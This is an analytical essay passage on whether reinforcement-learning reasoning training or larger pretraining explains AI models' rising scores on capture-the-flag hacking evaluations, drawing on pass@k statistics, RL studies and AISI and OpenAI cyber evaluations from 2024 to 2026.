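GPT-4o solved 1% of the professional challenges within ten attempts. It might have about a 0.1% chance per attempt on every challenge, or it might be able to solve one challenge in a hundred and have no chance on the rest. Assuming independent attempts, the two possibilities lead to very different scores:

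| | 12 attempts | 140 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chance on every challenge | 1% | 13% | 63% |
| No chance on most challenges | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the first case, GPT-4o would match o1's 13% after about 140 attempts per challenge, and o1's training would have made an existing ability far more reliable. In the second case, o1 would have learned to do something GPT-4o couldn't. OpenAI stopped at ten or twelve attempts, too few to tell the two cases apart.

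Comparing pass@1 with pass@12 wouldn't answer the question either, because extra attempts at first widen the gap between two weak models. If each model's chance of success were the same on every challenge, o1's lead over GPT-4o would grow from about one point at pass@1 to 12 points at pass@12, and would start shrinking only after about 230 attempts.

The most direct hacking evidence comes from the small Llama model that Muzsai and colleagues trained on cryptography challenges. It improved on easy challenges, which it already solved occasionally, but not on hard ones, which it almost never solved. Both results fit the first view, though such a small model is a poor stand-in for o1.

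### Teaching a model what it could not do

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned Manufactoria, an online game about sorting robots, into puzzles in a programming language they invented, so the language could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family within 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning on 742 puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

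Ordinary training failed because the model never succeeded and so received no reward to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, based on how many test cases each program passed. The model then began to produce occasional full solutions, in less than 1% of attempts. Next, they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate changed little for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to almost 100%. Someone who had stopped the experiment after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

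Sun and colleagues also point to earlier work called ProRL, which reported new abilities after prolonged reinforcement learning on puzzles where the base model did badly. In their own experiments, though, models trained on simulation problems could handle harder versions and some combinations of familiar skills, but did much worse when a problem required a qualitatively different solution, as an unfamiliar exploit may.

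Partial credit is also harder to give in a CTF challenge, since a flag is either right or wrong. A developer could reward intermediate steps, such as crashing the target program. OpenAI hasn't said whether it did this for the o-series.

Another way to deal with the lack of reward is to show the model a few solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled five models 256 times per problem to find problems at the edge of their ability. In each of three rounds, a stronger teacher wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and ordinary reinforcement learning followed. The average score at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. However, part of what the models learned with this method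 came from the teacher.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The researchers pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on those problems but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems just beyond that range, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on harder ones. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it works best near the limit of what the model can already do.

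If hacking works the same way, reasoning training could have given GPT-4o new ability in the professional tier, provided that OpenAI's training problems were hard enough but not out of reach. In the high-school tier, where GPT-4o already solved 19%, the training more likely improved reliability.

### Tasks that take many steps

In most of these experiments, models had to give a single answer, whereas a CTF challenge takes many rounds of commands. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They gave it 64 attempts per question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

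Some questions need a second search that depends on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. Training raised the number of these questions solved at least once from 77 to 81 out of 100. The trained model solved five that the untrained model never did, and missed one that the untrained model had solved. Its lead also grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

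Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands ability specifically on such sequential tasks, but their figures only weakly support this. Questions needing two independent searches showed the same change, with five gained and one lost. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of question gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

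Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a larger effect on four other interactive benchmarks, including programming and database queries. The trained models stayed ahead no matter how many attempts both versions had, but their lead shrank or reversed when each attempt allowed only a few rounds.

To explain this, Zhu and colleagues put a model and its trained version in the same situations partway through a task. The trained version chose the better next step in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of those in a simple navigation game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better step in about two thirds of cases. Starting from such mistakes, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original.

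OpenAI allowed o1 twice as many rounds per CTF attempt as GPT-4o. If Zhu and colleagues' result carries over to hacking, a reasoning model benefits more from a higher round limit, so some of o1's gain over GPT-4o could depend on the extra rounds. But Zhu and colleagues tested small models, and none of their tasks involved security.

Long tasks also make it hard to tell whether training has created an ability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose an exploit takes 40 steps, and a model gets each right 80% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake. It completes the exploit about once in 7,500 attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model succeeds in about 13% of attempts and has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts. In principle, the original model could already carry out the exploit, but a test of twelve attempts would almost certainly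 have missed it.

### What a larger base model adds

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it predicted that models with more pretraining would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. This would happen because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of including a success. If it solves the problem once in 100 attempts, the chance is about 8%. A better base model therefore learns from more of the hard problems in its training.

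*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured this effect in chess, using models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. Its researchers varied pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, and tested the models on chess puzzles. Over the range they studied, the score R after reinforcement learning with compute C approximately followed

R = R₀ + B log₁₀(C/C₀)

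Here R₀ is the score at a reference amount of compute C₀, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds B. Models pretrained on more data had both a higher starting score and a larger B, so their lead grew with further reinforcement learning. The researchers found the same pattern in 1-billion-parameter language models they had pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

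If the same holds for hacking, comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 understates how much pretraining scale can help, because GPT-4.5 lacked the reinforcement learning needed to get the full benefit of its pretraining.

The chess experiment also links pretraining to the dispute over new abilities. Reinforcement learning clearly raised pass@1. In the larger models, it barely changed pass@16, and using the same compute for more pretraining could raise pass@16 more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

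But more pretraining is not always the better use of compute. For the smallest model in that comparison, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found a similar trade-off across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned mathematics more efficiently, but with diminishing gains. At equal compute, a 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps.

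Pretraining also needs to include some material on the subject. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers varied how often a new setting for the problems appeared in the pretraining data. When the setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to it. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although pretraining had included only two-operation problems in that setting. Accounts of advanced exploits surely make up much less than 1% of the internet, but the threshold may be lower for large models, which retain more of the rare material in their training data.

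These results suggest that a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, trained like o1, would probably have beaten o1 on the high-school and collegiate tiers. Even allowing for changes to the test, GPT-4.5 would probably have given reinforcement learning more successes to build on in those tiers than GPT-4o did. The professional tier is much harder to predict, because GPT-4.5 barely improved on GPT-4o there.

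### GPT-5's smaller training run

OpenAI's next major release, GPT-5 in August 2025, did not test that prediction. Epoch AI estimates that it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

Epoch AI explains the choice with a hypothetical company that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. If reasoning methods make up for a tenfold cut in pretraining, the company could reach the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. OpenAI could have applied those methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and experimental compute while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Suitable training problems were also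 scarce.

If the estimate is right, GPT-5, like o1, had less pretraining than GPT-4.5 and much more reasoning training. It shows that a company could make a better general product without a larger training run. Any lead over GPT-4.5 in hacking would again have two possible causes.

The estimate also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5. A larger model may also have generated some of GPT-5's training data, in which case the estimate leaves out the compute used to pretrain that larger model.

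### The scores of 27% and 76%

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on CTF challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November. OpenAI doesn't give the challenges' difficulty tier or the number of attempts. By April 2026, its system cards reported scores only for professional challenges, so these scores may be for professional challenges too.

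GPT-5's 27% is less than half of o3's 59% on the professional tier, even though GPT-5 was OpenAI's new flagship and o3 was four months older. A difference in the test is a more likely explanation than GPT-5 being weaker. The number of attempts alone could explain the gap, since deep research with browsing more than doubled its professional score when it had twelve attempts instead of one. If the 27% is a pass@1 score, GPT-5 may have been at least as good as o3.

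OpenAI could also have changed the challenges or the harness, as it apparently did in late 2024. Reasoning effort also affects scores, as GPT-5's results on *CyberGym* show, and OpenAI doesn't say how much effort was used for the 27%.

The rise from 27% to 76% is easier to interpret because OpenAI presents the two scores as one series. The scores are three months apart, and GPT-4.5's pretraining run probably took at least that long. Better training after pretraining, better tools or longer attempts are therefore more likely causes than a new base model of that scale, although OpenAI could have started training one before August. The announcement gives no pretraining details for either model.

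### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The strongest cyber results of spring 2026 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Older tests could no longer measure such models well. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of Cybench, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the company's professional CTF test as saturated.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested o1 under an earlier name, had harder tasks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on expert-level CTF challenges and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. OpenAI's card reports AISI's results for the two OpenAI models on the expert tasks.

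| Model | Expert tasks, average success per attempt | The Last Ones, completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 1 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 73% | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |

The later figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second network simulation that no model had finished before. AISI doesn't explain the change for GPT-5.5.

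The gaps on the expert tasks are uncertain. With five attempts per task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%. These scores and their error margins fit a set of 21 tasks, which would mean GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. By Fisher's exact test, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 24% of the time.

The change since early 2025 is much too large to be luck. According to AISI, no model could complete any of its expert tasks before April 2025, the month OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. The timing fits the popular interpretation, but the models that later reached 67% and 73% differ from GPT-4.5 in many ways besides reasoning training.

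Inference compute is one such difference. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the expert tasks and 100 million on the network simulation, and performance was still improving at those limits. To compare models over time, AISI also ran separate tests, capped at 2.5 million tokens, of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend. Bigger token allowances therefore can't explain all of the progress, although newer models may use more of the 2.5 million tokens than older ones did.

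These results don't show how either developer pretrained its model. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI names broad sources of training data, including public web pages, licensed material and data from users, and says the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The card doesn't give the model's size, training compute or base model. AISI's two reports don't cover the size or training of Mythos Preview. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.5's better results on OpenAI's simulated networks to persistence, which seems more like an effect of training after pretraining, but it published no experiment to separate the effects of the two stages.

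The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview are the closest thing here to a comparison with pretraining held constant. They presumably share a base model, so any real improvement between them came from later training. One succeeded in six of ten attempts and the other in three, but this is weak evidence of a difference, since two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. Both checkpoints had also already had reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't measure its total effect.

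None of these models combines GPT-4.5's pretraining with reasoning training like o1's, which is the combination missing from the two-by-two comparison. GPT-5 probably had less pretraining than GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview may have had either more or less than GPT-4.5, and both came after at least a year of changes in data, architecture and reinforcement learning.

Outside estimates suggest that reasoning training grew faster than pretraining over that period. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. A run that size would use only about five times as much compute as the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning-training compute tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold in a year. But the chess results imply that the same increase in reinforcement learning improves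 performance more when the base model is better, so the faster growth of reasoning training doesn't show that it caused all the gains.

Epoch AI didn't expect the imbalance to last. Once reasoning training takes up a large share of the budget, tripling it costs almost as much as tripling everything, so pretraining becomes competitive again. It therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A model with more of both kinds of training could be much better at hacking than GPT-4.5 or o1, but its score alone wouldn't show which kind was responsible.
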